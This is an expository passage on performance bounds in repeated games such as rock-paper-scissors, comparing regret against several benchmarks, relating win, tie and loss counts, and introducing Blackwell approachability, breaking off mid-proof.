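# Performance bounds against an unknown opponent, measured against the best response under full information

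## Repeated games, best responses and what the player can see

In game theory and online learning, a performance bound is a proven limit on how far a player's result can fall short of some standard. One family of bounds concerns a player who faces the same opponent repeatedly without knowing the opponent's strategy, and often without knowing the payoffs. The standard is a hypothetical player who knows both from the start and plays the best response. If the gap between the two players' results stays small as the number of rounds grows, the real player has learned to play almost as well as one with full information.

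The subject draws on game theory and the study of multi-armed bandits. Game theory explains what a player can secure against any opponent, using a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. The study of multi-armed bandits deals with learning by trial, where someone must choose repeatedly among options of unknown worth, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates that study to a 1933 paper by Thompson and names medical trials as an early motivation, since a doctor wants to find the better drug without giving many patients the worse one.

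### Payoffs and strategies

Rock-paper-scissors has everything needed to fix the terms. Let a win pay 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The payoff matrix is the table that gives the player's payoff for every pair of moves, with the player's move on the left and the opponent's along the top:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

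In general, a game has n actions, and u(a,b) is the player's payoff when the player chooses a and the opponent chooses b. Over T rounds, the player has W wins, D ties and L losses, where W + D + L = T, and the net payoff is W − L.

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses, and symmetric, because both players have the same actions and payoff rules. The University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial Sheet 3* (2022) gives the condition for such games as u(a,b) = −u(b,a) for every pair of actions, where u(a,b) is the payoff from playing a against b. Paper earns 1 against rock, so rock must earn −1 against paper, and every action must tie with itself.

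A player who always chooses the same action follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, such as one third for each of three actions. If the player mixes with probabilities p and the opponent with probabilities q, the expected payoff u(p,q) is the average of the matrix entries, each weighted by the probability of its pair of actions.

Mixing matters because an opponent can punish anything predictable. A player who always plays rock loses every round to paper, while a player who mixes in equal thirds has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against every opponent, since each of the opponent's moves beats one of the three, ties with one and loses to one. This leads to the value of the game, the expected payoff per round that a player who knows a zero-sum game can guarantee against every opponent:

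v = max over p of min over q of u(p,q).

The player picks the mixture whose worst case is least bad. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the opponent can keep the player from doing better than this worst case. Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that this holds even if each player knows the other's strategy.

In a symmetric zero-sum game the value is 0. If some mixture p guaranteed the player a positive average, the opponent could also play p. Symmetry gives u(p,p) = −u(p,p), so the average would be 0, which is a contradiction. By the same argument the opponent cannot guarantee a positive average, so the value is 0 by the minimax theorem. Without symmetry the value can be any number. For example, if the opponent won every tie in rock-paper-scissors, the value would be −1/3.

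### The best response

The value describes what a player can secure when nothing is known about the opponent. Most opponents are not that dangerous. Take one who plays rock, paper and scissors with odds 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each round independently of the last. The three replies have these expected payoffs:

- paper beats rock and loses to scissors: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- rock beats scissors and loses to paper: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
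- scissors beats paper and loses to rock: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

A best response is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Here it is paper, which earns an average of 0.1 per round. The other two actions average 0 and −0.1, so no mixture of the three does better than paper alone. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who knew the opponent's odds would expect a net payoff of 100, while a player who chose each action a third of the time would expect 0.

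The equal mixture is safe but gives up the 100. Always playing paper earns the 100, but only while the opponent keeps to those odds. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses every round. Against an opponent who also plays the equal mixture, every reply earns 0 on average, so playing safe gives up nothing.

### What the player sees

So far the player has known the matrix. In much of the theory the player does not, and the actions might as well be three unmarked buttons. What can then be learned depends on what comes back after each round. Suppose the player's button turns out to be scissors and the opponent's rock:

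| Feedback | What the player knows after the round |
|---|---|
| The matrix beforehand, then the opponent's move | Everything: scissors lost, paper would have won, rock would have tied |
| All payoffs after the round (full feedback) | The three buttons would have paid 0, 1 and −1 |
| The payoff received and the opponent's move | This button paid −1 against that one |
| Only the payoff received (bandit feedback) | This button paid −1 |
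| Only the opponent's move | The opponent pressed a certain button; who won stays unknown |

In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour illustrate bandit feedback with a commuter who learns how long the chosen road took but not how long the others would have taken. Such players have to explore, because they learn nothing about actions they never try. In Slivkins's example of full feedback, an investor buys one stock a day but sees all the prices in the evening, and so does not need to explore.

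Papers on games with bandit feedback have often left unclear whether the player sees the opponent's move as well as the payoff. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, call a player who sees only the payoff *uninformed* and one who also sees the move *informed*. In their model, as in many others, the payoff is noisy, so each round the player sees a random number whose mean is the matrix entry.

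In the last row of the table, the player never finds out whether any round was a win. This setting comes from a 2010 paper by Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, who proved that in a symmetric game such a player can still keep the average payoff close to the value of the game. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies the same problem in Markov games, where the payoffs depend on a state that the players' moves can change.

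### Who the opponent is

A bound also depends on what it assumes about the opponent. The most tractable opponent follows a fixed, deterministic rule, so the history of play determines its next move. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies several such opponents, including one who always plays a best response to the player's previous move. Someone who knows the rule and the payoff matrix can predict every move the opponent makes.

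An opponent with fixed odds, like the one who favours rock, draws each move independently from the same mixed strategy. A player can't predict any single move with certainty, but the observed frequencies approach the fixed odds over many rounds, so the player can estimate them.

One can also assume nothing about the pattern and allow any sequence of moves fixed before the first round. Such an opponent is usually called oblivious, because its moves do not depend on what the player does. An adaptive opponent's moves may depend on the player's earlier actions. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) also lets the adaptive opponent know the matrix and see the probabilities with which the player is about to choose, but not the choice itself.

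These classes overlap. An opponent who plays whatever beats the player's previous move follows a fixed rule and is also adaptive, and the record of play against such an opponent can be misleading about which reply is best. If the player chooses rock 100 times, the opponent plays paper from the second round on, so the record suggests that scissors would have won 99 rounds. But a player who had chosen scissors throughout would have met rock and lost nearly all of them. The best response is to cycle through rock, scissors and paper, which wins every round after the first. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the general point that comparisons in hindsight have a simple meaning when the opponent is oblivious but need a more careful definition when the opponent is adaptive.

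### A shortfall that grows more slowly than T

The benchmark is the hypothetical, better-informed player, and regret is the benchmark's total payoff minus the player's. Other possible benchmarks include the value of the game and the best single action in hindsight. Some regret is unavoidable because the player will do badly in some rounds while learning. The important question is how regret grows with the number of rounds, T.

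If regret is 0.1T, the player earns on average 0.1 less per round than the benchmark, however long the game lasts. If regret grows more slowly than T, regret divided by T shrinks towards zero, and the player's average payoff catches up with the benchmark's or passes it. Such regret is called sublinear and written o(T). O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T.

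A concrete case is an algorithm that Blum and Mansour describe for full feedback. Its expected total is at most 2√(T ln n) worse than that of the best single action, when each round costs between 0 and 1. With payoffs from −1 to 1 the range is twice as wide and the bound doubles, which for three actions comes to about 4.2√T. Here it is beside the expected shortfall of a player who mixes in equal thirds against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent and never learns anything:

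| Rounds T | Equal thirds, 0.1T | Bound, 4.2√T | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 419 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 4,193 | 0.0042 |

Until about round 1,760, the bound guarantees less than blind mixing already delivers. After that, the learner's guarantee is better, and its advantage keeps growing. Sublinear regret is a long-run guarantee, and the constant in front of the bound determines how many rounds it takes to overtake blind mixing.

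Regret can sometimes grow more slowly than √T, but this may depend on what the player observes. Zhang measures regret against the value of an unknown game, with an arbitrary adaptive opponent. A player who sees only payoffs cannot avoid regret of order √T, even if the game comes from a small, fixed family with two actions per player. A player who also sees the opponent's moves can keep regret within a constant times (log T)² in any finite game.

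### Averages and worst cases

Most of these guarantees concern expected payoff, averaged over the player's random choices, the opponent's, and any noise in the payoffs. The result of a single run can be far from this average. Over 100 rounds against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, always choosing paper gives the highest possible expected net payoff, 10, but the standard deviation is about 8.3, and roughly one such run in ten ends with more losses than wins. Some theorems therefore bound the regret of a single run with a stated probability, such as 95 percent.

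A worst-case guarantee holds for every opponent in a stated class, including the most damaging one. Such a guarantee can also be an average over the player's random choices, as in Blum and Mansour's bound, which holds for every possible sequence of losses. The bound would fail without randomness. Blum and Mansour prove that for any deterministic algorithm there is a sequence on which it incurs the full loss in all T rounds, although some single action would have incurred a loss in at most T/n of them. Such a sequence is easy to build because anyone who knows the algorithm can predict its next move.

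O'Donoghue and colleagues proved in 2021 that a player who sees payoffs and moves can keep regret against the value to about √(nmT) in every game with n actions on one side and m on the other. Zhang's bound grows far more slowly with T, but its constant depends on the payoff matrix and may be very large for some matrices. For a short match in an unknown game, the 2021 bound can therefore be more informative.

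### The question Blum and Dutz leave open

Blum and Dutz study a player who sees neither the matrix nor the payoffs (the last row of the feedback table). They show how this player can win all but a limited number of rounds against several opponents who follow fixed rules, provided that every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one.

At the end of the paper, Blum and Dutz consider opponents who randomise, against whom a player can no longer aim to win nearly every round. Even a player who knows that the opponent plays rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, wins only 40 percent of rounds by playing paper, ties 30 percent and loses 30 percent. Some random opponents are also good learners, and against them a player can hope for no more than the value of the game. Blum and Dutz therefore suggest bounds on performance "relative to the best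 possible strategy given full information" about the matrix, the payoffs and the opponent's strategy.

In symbols, let σ be the opponent's strategy, of whatever kind, and let V(u,σ,T) be the highest expected total payoff that any plan could earn over T rounds by someone who knew both u and σ. The player knows neither. The task is to find a way of playing, and a function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, such that

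V(u,σ,T) − (the player's expected total payoff) ≤ f(T)

for every matrix u and every strategy σ in some stated class.

The benchmark V depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, V is T against the opponent who responds to the player's previous move, 0.1T against the one who favours rock, and 0 against one who plays each move with equal probability. An expected net payoff of 50 after 1,000 rounds is 950 below V against the first opponent and 50 below V against the second. No player could expect a payoff of 50 against the third.

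## Choosing what to compare the player with

V, the total a player with full information could get, is one of four common benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters because the same 1,000 rounds can be perfect by one and a failure by another.

### Four benchmarks and their order

Let bₜ be the move the opponent actually made in round t.

- The value benchmark is T·v, where v is the value of the game. Regret against it is Nash regret, after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are the ones that secure the value.
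- The single-action benchmark is maxₐ Σₜ u(a,bₜ), the total of the best single action in hindsight. Regret against it is external regret.
- The move-by-move benchmark is Σₜ maxₐ u(a,bₜ), the total of someone who saw each move before answering it.
- The rule benchmark is V(u,σ,T) = max over π of E[Σₜ u(aₜ,bₜ)]. Here π is any plan for playing, however complicated, and the moves bₜ are the ones the opponent's strategy σ produces when it faces π. This benchmark therefore counts the opponent's reactions.

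Anyone with the matrix and a record of the match can compute the single-action and move-by-move benchmarks. The value benchmark requires only the matrix, but V requires the opponent's strategy, which a record may never reveal.

For every record of play, T·v is at most the single-action benchmark, which is at most the move-by-move benchmark. To prove the first inequality, take a mixture p* that guarantees the value. It earns at least v on average against any move, so it earns at least T·v against the moves on record. That total is a weighted average of what each action would have earned against the same moves, with the probabilities in p* as weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some single action would have earned T·v or more. For the second inequality, fix the best single action. In each round it pays at most as much as the best reply to that round's move, and adding up the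 rounds gives the result. In one line:

T·v ≤ Σₜ u(p*,bₜ) = Σₐ p*(a) Σₜ u(a,bₜ) ≤ maxₐ Σₜ u(a,bₜ) ≤ Σₜ maxₐ u(a,bₜ).

Nash regret therefore never exceeds external regret. Blum and Mansour use this to show that a player with external regret R has an average payoff of at least v − R/T.

V is at least T·v, because playing p* in every round is one of the available plans, but V can be larger or smaller than the single-action benchmark. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors sees the player's probabilities before each round and picks the best reply to them. No plan can then earn more than 0 on average, so V is 0. If the real player chooses rock every time, the opponent always plays paper, and the single-action benchmark is T because scissors would have won every round. If the opponent instead plays whatever beats the player's previous move, V is about T. But when the real player picks each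 move with probability 1/3, the opponent's moves are also evenly mixed, and the best single action earns close to 0.

### Same move counts, different best results

Two simple opponents show how far apart the benchmarks can be. One cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order, and the other picks uniformly at random. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes both among 43 programs that play matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs come from tournaments that Darse Billings organised.

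The cycling program plays rock 334 times and paper and scissors 333 times each. The random program plays each move 333 times, give or take 15, so it is hard to tell the two programs apart from the counts alone.

| Benchmark over 1,000 rounds | Cycling opponent | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 |
| Single action | 1 | about 27 on average |
| Move by move | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule (V) | 1,000 | 0 |

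The 1 comes from the extra rock, which always choosing paper would have beaten. The 27 comes from luck, because random counts are slightly uneven and one action happens to profit. This gain averages about 0.85√T, so the gain per round approaches zero as T grows. Measured by the value or by the best single action, both opponents offer about 0 per round.

A player who knows the opponent's cycle wins all 1,000 rounds by playing paper, scissors and rock in turn. Against the random opponent, every plan has an expected payoff of 0. The move-by-move benchmark is 1,000 in both cases, and only V distinguishes the two opponents.

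V separates them because it assumes a player who knows the opponent's rule but can't foresee its dice rolls. Any opponent's move depends on a rule, the history of play and possibly dice. A player who knows only the rule must choose a plan before the dice are rolled and average over the outcomes, which gives max over π of E[total]. A player who can also foresee the dice picks the best plan for each outcome, which gives E[max over π of total]. The second value is never smaller than the first, and against the random opponent it is 1,000 while the first is 0. "The best response to the opponent" is therefore ambiguous unless one says whether the player knows only the rule or the dice as well. Blum and Dutz ask for a comparison with a player who knows the opponent's strategy, and V follows the natural reading of "strategy" as the rule.

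This distinction has come up in practice, since a computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic program too. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a discussion of his first tournament, Billings (1999) reported that an entry by Tim Dierks reverse-engineered the random number generator and scored 100 percent against the random player. Billings named it the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the real contest. If the player can crack an opponent's generator, the table entry for that opponent should be 1,000 rather than 0.

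### Nash regret can be negative without limit

The value benchmark does not depend on who the opponent is. Suppose a theorem caps a player's Nash regret at 100 after 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent plays only rock. The player satisfies the theorem by finishing with a net payoff of −100, by finishing at 0, or by winning every round, which gives a Nash regret of −1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the player noticed that the opponent plays only rock.

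Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, object that Nash regret is "only meaningful when facing a best-response opponent". Against a player who can be exploited, it can fall linearly towards minus infinity, which technically counts as sublinear. They prefer external regret, partly because they say it never goes negative. But a player who wins all 1,000 rounds against the cycling opponent has an external regret of 1 − 1,000 = −999. Low external regret does ensure that the player gains when the opponent's move counts are lopsided. Take an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Always choosing rock earns 0.4 per round, so a player whose external regret stays below 100 over 1,000 rounds must score about 300 or more. A cap of 100 on Nash regret would allow a loss of 100.

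The 0.2/0.2/0.6 opponent comes from O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, also the source of the √(nmT) bound mentioned earlier. They use this example to defend Nash regret. Against this opponent, Exp3, a standard algorithm for low external regret, drifts towards always choosing rock. Their own algorithms learn to mix in equal thirds, which wins nothing extra but is safe against anyone. If the opponent suddenly changes, Exp3 suffers much larger losses. They argue that in many applications the goal is to solve the game and be robust, and exploitation is secondary. Nash regret is meant for opponents who know the matrix and the player's probabilities and always pick the best reply. It can't go negative against them, because they never leave the player more than v per round on average.

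Their experiments suggest that the choice is a trade-off. They ran several algorithms for 1,000 rounds on a randomly generated game with ten actions for the player and five for the opponent. In one setting the opponent drew moves from odds that changed every 50 rounds, and in the other it always played the best reply.

| Algorithm | Mean payoff, changing odds | Rounds with a negative payoff | Mean payoff, best-reply opponent |
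|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning (built for Nash regret) | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 |
| Exp3 (built for external regret) | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 |
| Naive UCB (ignores the opponent) | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 |

The algorithm that ignored the opponent earned the most when the opponent was not trying to win, and lost heavily when the opponent was. These results come from a single random game, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in other games.

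How far the value benchmark falls below what a player could win depends on the field of opponents. Billings refused entries that played at random, telling entrants that such a program would inevitably finish near the middle because it cannot exploit weaker ones. He separated "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which takes risks to profit from an opponent's weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues found that, against their 43 programs, the uniform player averaged 0.00 per match, while the best program, Greenberg, averaged 288.15.

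### The Bayes envelope

The single-action benchmark has an older form, stated as an average per round. Mannor and Shimkin, in *On-line Learning with Imperfect Monitoring*, define the Bayes envelope as the highest average payoff a player could have secured by knowing in advance how often the opponent would play each move. If q holds those frequencies, the envelope is

BE(q) = max over p of u(p,q).

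Against known frequencies, no mixture does better than the best single action, so T·BE(q) equals the single-action benchmark. In rock-paper-scissors, BE(q) is the highest average score among the three moves. The average score is the frequency of rock minus that of scissors for paper, scissors minus paper for rock, and paper minus rock for scissors. BE(q) is 0, the value of the game, when the three moves are equally frequent, and positive otherwise. It is 0.1 at frequencies of 0.4/0.3/0.3, 0.4 at 0.2/0.2/0.6, and 1 when the opponent always makes the same move.

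The idea goes back to the statistician James Hannan. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes his 1957 paper on repeated play, in which he measured a player's average result against the envelope at the frequencies of the opponent's moves. Hannan's strategy plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. Few people noticed the result until the 1990s. Researchers now call a strategy "Hannan consistent" if its average shortfall against the envelope vanishes in the long run.

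Mannor and Shimkin call a benchmark of this kind attainable if some strategy keeps the player's long-run average payoff from falling below it, with probability one, whatever the opponent does. The Bayes envelope is attainable when the player sees the payoffs, but it may not be when the player sees less. In one of their examples, a computer sends packets over one of three links, only one of which works at a time, and receives a one-bit hint without learning whether the packet arrived. The hint is *a* when link 1 works, *b* when link 3 works, and a coin flip when link 2 works. A network where link 2 always works produces the same hints as one where links 1 and 3 each work half the time. A sender that knew how often each link works would deliver every packet in the first network and half in the second. If the first network is chosen with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, the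 envelope averages 2/3, but no sender can deliver more than 1/3 of its packets on average.

For such cases Mannor and Shimkin lower the benchmark to the best payoff the player can guarantee against every set of frequencies that fits the signals. *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes* similarly lowers the benchmark for games whose state changes during play. In those games the player may be unable to attain the envelope itself, and the guarantee holds for a lower, convex version of it.

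### When the opponent reacts

The single-action benchmark ignores the opponent's reactions, and tournament results show how much this can matter. In rock-paper-scissors the benchmark is at least T·v = 0, whatever the record of play. But when Lanctot and colleagues entered players that repeated a single action against the 43 programs, many of which adapt to their opponent's play, the rock player lost an average of 610 per match of 1,000 rounds, the paper player 614 and the scissors player 648.

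Policy regret addresses this by comparing the player with what an alternative would have earned after the opponent's reactions to it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, even though policy regret seems the more demanding standard. In the paper's example, repeating the action played in both of the last two rounds gives a reward of 1/2. Switching after two equal actions gives 1, and if the last two actions differed, every action gives 0.

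A player who never switches earns about T/2, and no plan does noticeably better, because every payoff of 1 leads to a 0 in the next round. If the history is held fixed, however, switching would have paid 1 in every round, so this player's external regret is about T/2. A player who alternates between two actions earns 0 in every round. Given that history, any other action would also have paid 0, so the external regret is 0, even though the player earned about T/2 less than by never switching. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* describes a similar case, an algorithm with low regret that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

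Policy regret depends on the alternatives the player is compared with. Often these are only the single actions, which can make the benchmark too low. Against the opponent who beats the player's previous move, repeating any single action loses nearly every round and totals about −T. A player who chooses uniformly at random earns an expected total of 0, so their policy regret is about −T even though V is about T. The definition in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a class of policies that may depend on the history of play. If that class includes the plan that beats this opponent's next move each round, the benchmark rises to about T.

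### What makes each benchmark attainable

A player who knows the matrix reaches the value benchmark on average against any opponent by playing p*, and one who has to learn the payoffs can still come close. A player can also match the single-action benchmark against any sequence of moves, up to a regret of order √T, as a later section proves. But that benchmark equals what a different choice would have earned only if the opponent does not react to the player's moves.

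Blum and Mansour prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss close to the move-by-move benchmark unless the player can predict the opponent's moves. Given any algorithm with N actions, they set each round's loss to 0 for the action the algorithm is least likely to choose and 1 for all the others. That action has a probability of at most 1/N, so the algorithm's expected loss is at least 1 − 1/N per round, while the best reply to each round loses nothing. With three actions, the algorithm's expected loss over 1,000 rounds is at least about 667.

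V is an intermediate benchmark. If the opponent chooses moves with fixed probabilities, the player can learn V by counting those moves. If the opponent reacts to the player, the player needs the opponent's memory to be limited, because a single early mistake can be impossible to repair against an opponent with unlimited memory.

| Benchmark | What the player must assume about the opponent |
|---|---|
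| Value, T·v | Nothing |
| Best single action | Nothing, but the comparison is only realistic if the opponent does not react |
| Best reply to each move | The moves are predictable, for example because they follow a deterministic rule from a known list |
| Best response to the whole rule, V | Fixed odds, or an unchanging rule that depends only on the player's last few moves |

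## What a bound on wins, losses or ties says about the other two

All four benchmarks compare total payoffs, but many combinations of wins, ties and losses add up to the same total. A guarantee on the total therefore may not determine how many rounds the player will lose.

### Net payoff and the number of ties

Write S for the net payoff. Adding S = W − L to W + D + L = T removes L, and subtracting it removes W:

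W = (T − D + S)/2

L = (T − D − S)/2

The result of a match depends on two numbers, S and D, and S alone fixes very little. A player with a net payoff of 0 after 1,000 rounds may have tied every round, or won 500 and lost 500. A net payoff of 100 is compatible with all of these results:

| Ties | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 450 |
| 400 | 350 | 250 |
| 900 | 100 | 0 |

The copycat algorithm of Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, explained in a later section, keeps S from falling far below 0 in a symmetric game but does not limit D. Blum and Dutz aim to win nearly every round, which would bound all three counts, because a W close to T leaves few rounds for ties or losses.

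It is also possible to bound losses alone. In *BL-WoLF*, Conitzer and Sandholm evaluate a learner by the losses it accumulates, however many rounds it takes to learn. In one of their games, m of the actions form a circle in which each beats the one before it, and the remaining actions, called duds here, lose to everything in the circle. All other pairs tie. The learner, who doesn't know which actions are which, repeats one action until it loses, then switches to the action that beat it. A dud can never win, so each loss reveals another member of the circle. After at most m losses, the learner can play all the actions in the circle with equal probability, which guarantees the game's value, 0.

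Ties carry no penalty for this learner and may give it no information. If the opponent always plays the learner's own action, all T rounds are ties, so the learner stays within its bound on losses but never wins. Someone who knew the circle and the opponent's habit could have won every round.

### Converting one kind of bound into another

Let W\*, D\* and L\* be the benchmark's counts. Regret in net payoff is

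(W\* − L\*) − (W − L) = (W\* − W) + (L − L\*),

the shortfall in wins plus the excess in losses. What follows from a cap R on this sum depends on how often the benchmark loses.

**When the benchmark wins every round**, W\* = T and L\* = 0. Since T − W = D + L, regret equals D + 2L, so each tie adds 1 and each loss adds 2. If regret is at most R, then 2L ≤ R, so the player loses at most R/2 rounds. Also, D + L ≤ D + 2L ≤ R, so the player fails to win at most R rounds. Neither limit can be improved, because with R = 100 the player may have 50 losses and no ties, or 100 ties and no losses.

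Conversely, if there are at most M non-wins, regret is D + 2L ≤ 2(D + L) ≤ 2M. Regret therefore always lies between the number of non-wins and twice that number. Against an opponent whom an informed player could beat every time, a mistake bound on non-wins, of the kind the next section proves, is equivalent to a regret bound up to a factor of two.

A cap on wrong predictions is weaker than a cap on non-wins. Blum and Dutz give an example with six actions and an opponent who plays a best response to the player's previous move. The player predicts every move correctly but chooses replies from a wrong payoff matrix that fits everything the opponent has done. The results repeat in the order tie, loss, loss. After 900 rounds the player has made no wrong predictions but has 300 ties, 600 losses and a regret of 1,500.

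Suppose the benchmark never loses, as when a player can foresee every move in a symmetric game and copy it to get at least a tie. Then L\* = 0, and regret is (W\* − W) + L. If regret is at most R, the shortfall in wins, W\* − W, is at most R − L, and therefore at most R.

The player can have low regret and still lose many more rounds than the benchmark, because extra wins can offset the losses. If the benchmark ties all 1,000 rounds and the player wins 500 and loses 500, regret is 0.

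**The benchmark sometimes loses.** Rearranging the formula gives W\* − W = regret + L\* − L, so the shortfall in wins can exceed the regret by as much as L\*. Suppose a player can bet or pass. A bet wins if the opponent plays left and loses if the opponent plays right, while passing always ties. If the opponent plays left with probability 0.6, the best response is always to bet, which over 1,000 rounds gives an expected 600 wins and 400 losses, a net payoff of 200. A player who always passes has a regret of 200 but expects 600 fewer wins.

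If the opponent plays left and right equally often, betting and passing both have an expected net payoff of 0. A player who always passes therefore has no regret but 500 fewer wins than one who always bets.

These conversions are arithmetic on the counts, so they apply to a single match as well as to averages. For example, if regret against a benchmark that wins every round is at most R with probability 95 percent, then losses are at most R/2 with probability at least 95 percent.

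### The best response depends on what the player counts

So far the benchmark has been the plan with the highest net payoff. A player who cares mainly about winning, or mainly about not losing, may need a different plan against the same opponent. Suppose the opponent picks among three columns with odds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the player has three rows. The table gives the payoffs and the expected counts over 1,000 rounds:

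| Row | Column 1 (0.5) | Column 2 (0.3) | Column 3 (0.2) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 300 | 500 | 200 | 100 |

A wins most often, B never loses, and C has the highest net payoff. Each is the best response for someone.

The best choice among A, B and C depends on how much a tie is worth. If a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a tie t, where t is between 0 and 1, the expected score per round is 0.5 for A, t for B and 0.3 + 0.5t for C. A and C score the same when 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.5t, which gives t = 0.4, and B and C do when t = 0.3 + 0.5t, which gives t = 0.6. A is therefore best when t is below 0.4, C when t is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B when t is above 0.6.

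Common scoring rules fall on different sides of these limits. Chess gives half a point for a draw, so t = 0.5 and C is best with 550 points, while A and B get 500 each. Most football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw, so t = 1/3 and A is best with 1,500 points, while C gets 1,400 and B gets 1,000.

The formula for W explains why chess scoring agrees with net payoff:

W + tD = (T + S)/2 + (t − 1/2)D.

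At t = 1/2 the last term disappears, and the score depends only on S. At any other t, ties carry a bonus or a penalty that net payoff leaves out. Against this opponent, a learner with low regret in net payoff ends up playing C nearly all the time and falls about 100 football points behind A in every 1,000 rounds. That gap grows linearly with T even though the regret in net payoff does not. To get a guarantee on football points, the player has to run the learning algorithm on them and compare the result with the best plan for that score. Likewise, a learner that receives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else will shift towards A and lose half its rounds.

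Ties can also change what the opponent does next. One opponent in Blum and Dutz repeats an action after a win and switches to another after a loss. They have to treat this as two opponents, one that reacts to a tie as it would to a win and one that reacts as it would to a loss.

Some goals do not correspond to any single t. Suppose the player wants as many wins as possible but can accept at most 350 losses in 1,000 rounds. Against the same opponent, the best strategy is to play A and C half the time each, for an expected 400 wins, 250 ties and 350 losses. No value of t makes this mixture the only best choice. At t = 0.4 it scores the same as A alone, C alone or any other mixture of the two, and at every other t, either A alone or C alone scores more. A player with a goal like this needs a guarantee that covers wins, ties and losses together.

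### Guarantees on all three counts together

One way to state such a guarantee is to record each win as the vector (1,0,0), each tie as (0,1,0) and each loss as (0,0,1). The average over a match of T rounds is then (W/T, D/T, L/T). The player chooses a set K of acceptable averages, such as those with losses in at most a third of rounds, and tries to bring the average into K.

The basic theorem for goals like this comes from David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), which calls a set approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the distance between the average vector and the set down to zero, whatever the opponent does. In Ablin and Cohen's statement of the theorem for matrix games, a closed, convex set K is approachable if and only if, for every mixture q the opponent might use, the player has some reply whose expected vector lies in K. A set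 is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The condition is easy to check because it lets the player see q before replying, but the conclusion covers a player who never knows the opponent's next move in advance. The condition is also necessary, because if some q has no acceptable reply, the opponent can play q in every round and keep the average away from K.

When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem shows that if the player can answer every q with an expected payoff of at least c, one fixed mixture guarantees c against every q from the first round. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) points out that this fails for vector payoffs, which is why approachability concerns the long-run average. In an example from Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan's *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*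 (2010), the player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and the goal is x = y. The player can match any y known in advance, but no single x matches every y.

This goal is easy to reach over many rounds. If the player always repeats the opponent's previous number, the two totals never differ by more than 1, so the averages after T rounds differ by at most 1/T.

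### A method that reaches the set

Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, give a method with a short proof. It requires a player who knows the matrix and sees the opponent's moves. The player keeps a running list of target vectors, all inside K, and tries to keep pace with their sum. Let G be the sum of the targets so far minus the sum of the player's expected outcome vectors so far. Its three entries are the amounts by which the player lags in wins, ties and losses. In each round the player does the following:

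1. Use the entries of G as the current worth of a win, a tie and a loss. Each pair of moves now has a single payoff, and the game is an ordinary zero-sum game.
2. Play the mixture that secures the value of this game.
3. Find the mixture q with which the opponent could hold the player to that value. Pick a reply to q whose expected vector lies in K, which exists by Blackwell's condition, and add this vector z to the list of targets.

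Let x be the expected outcome vector of the round, given the opponent's actual move. The player's mixture secures the value, so G·x is at least the value. The mixture q keeps every reply down to the value, so G·z is at most the value. Hence G·(z − x) ≤ 0, and

|G + z − x|² = |G|² + 2G·(z − x) + |z − x|² ≤ |G|² + 2.

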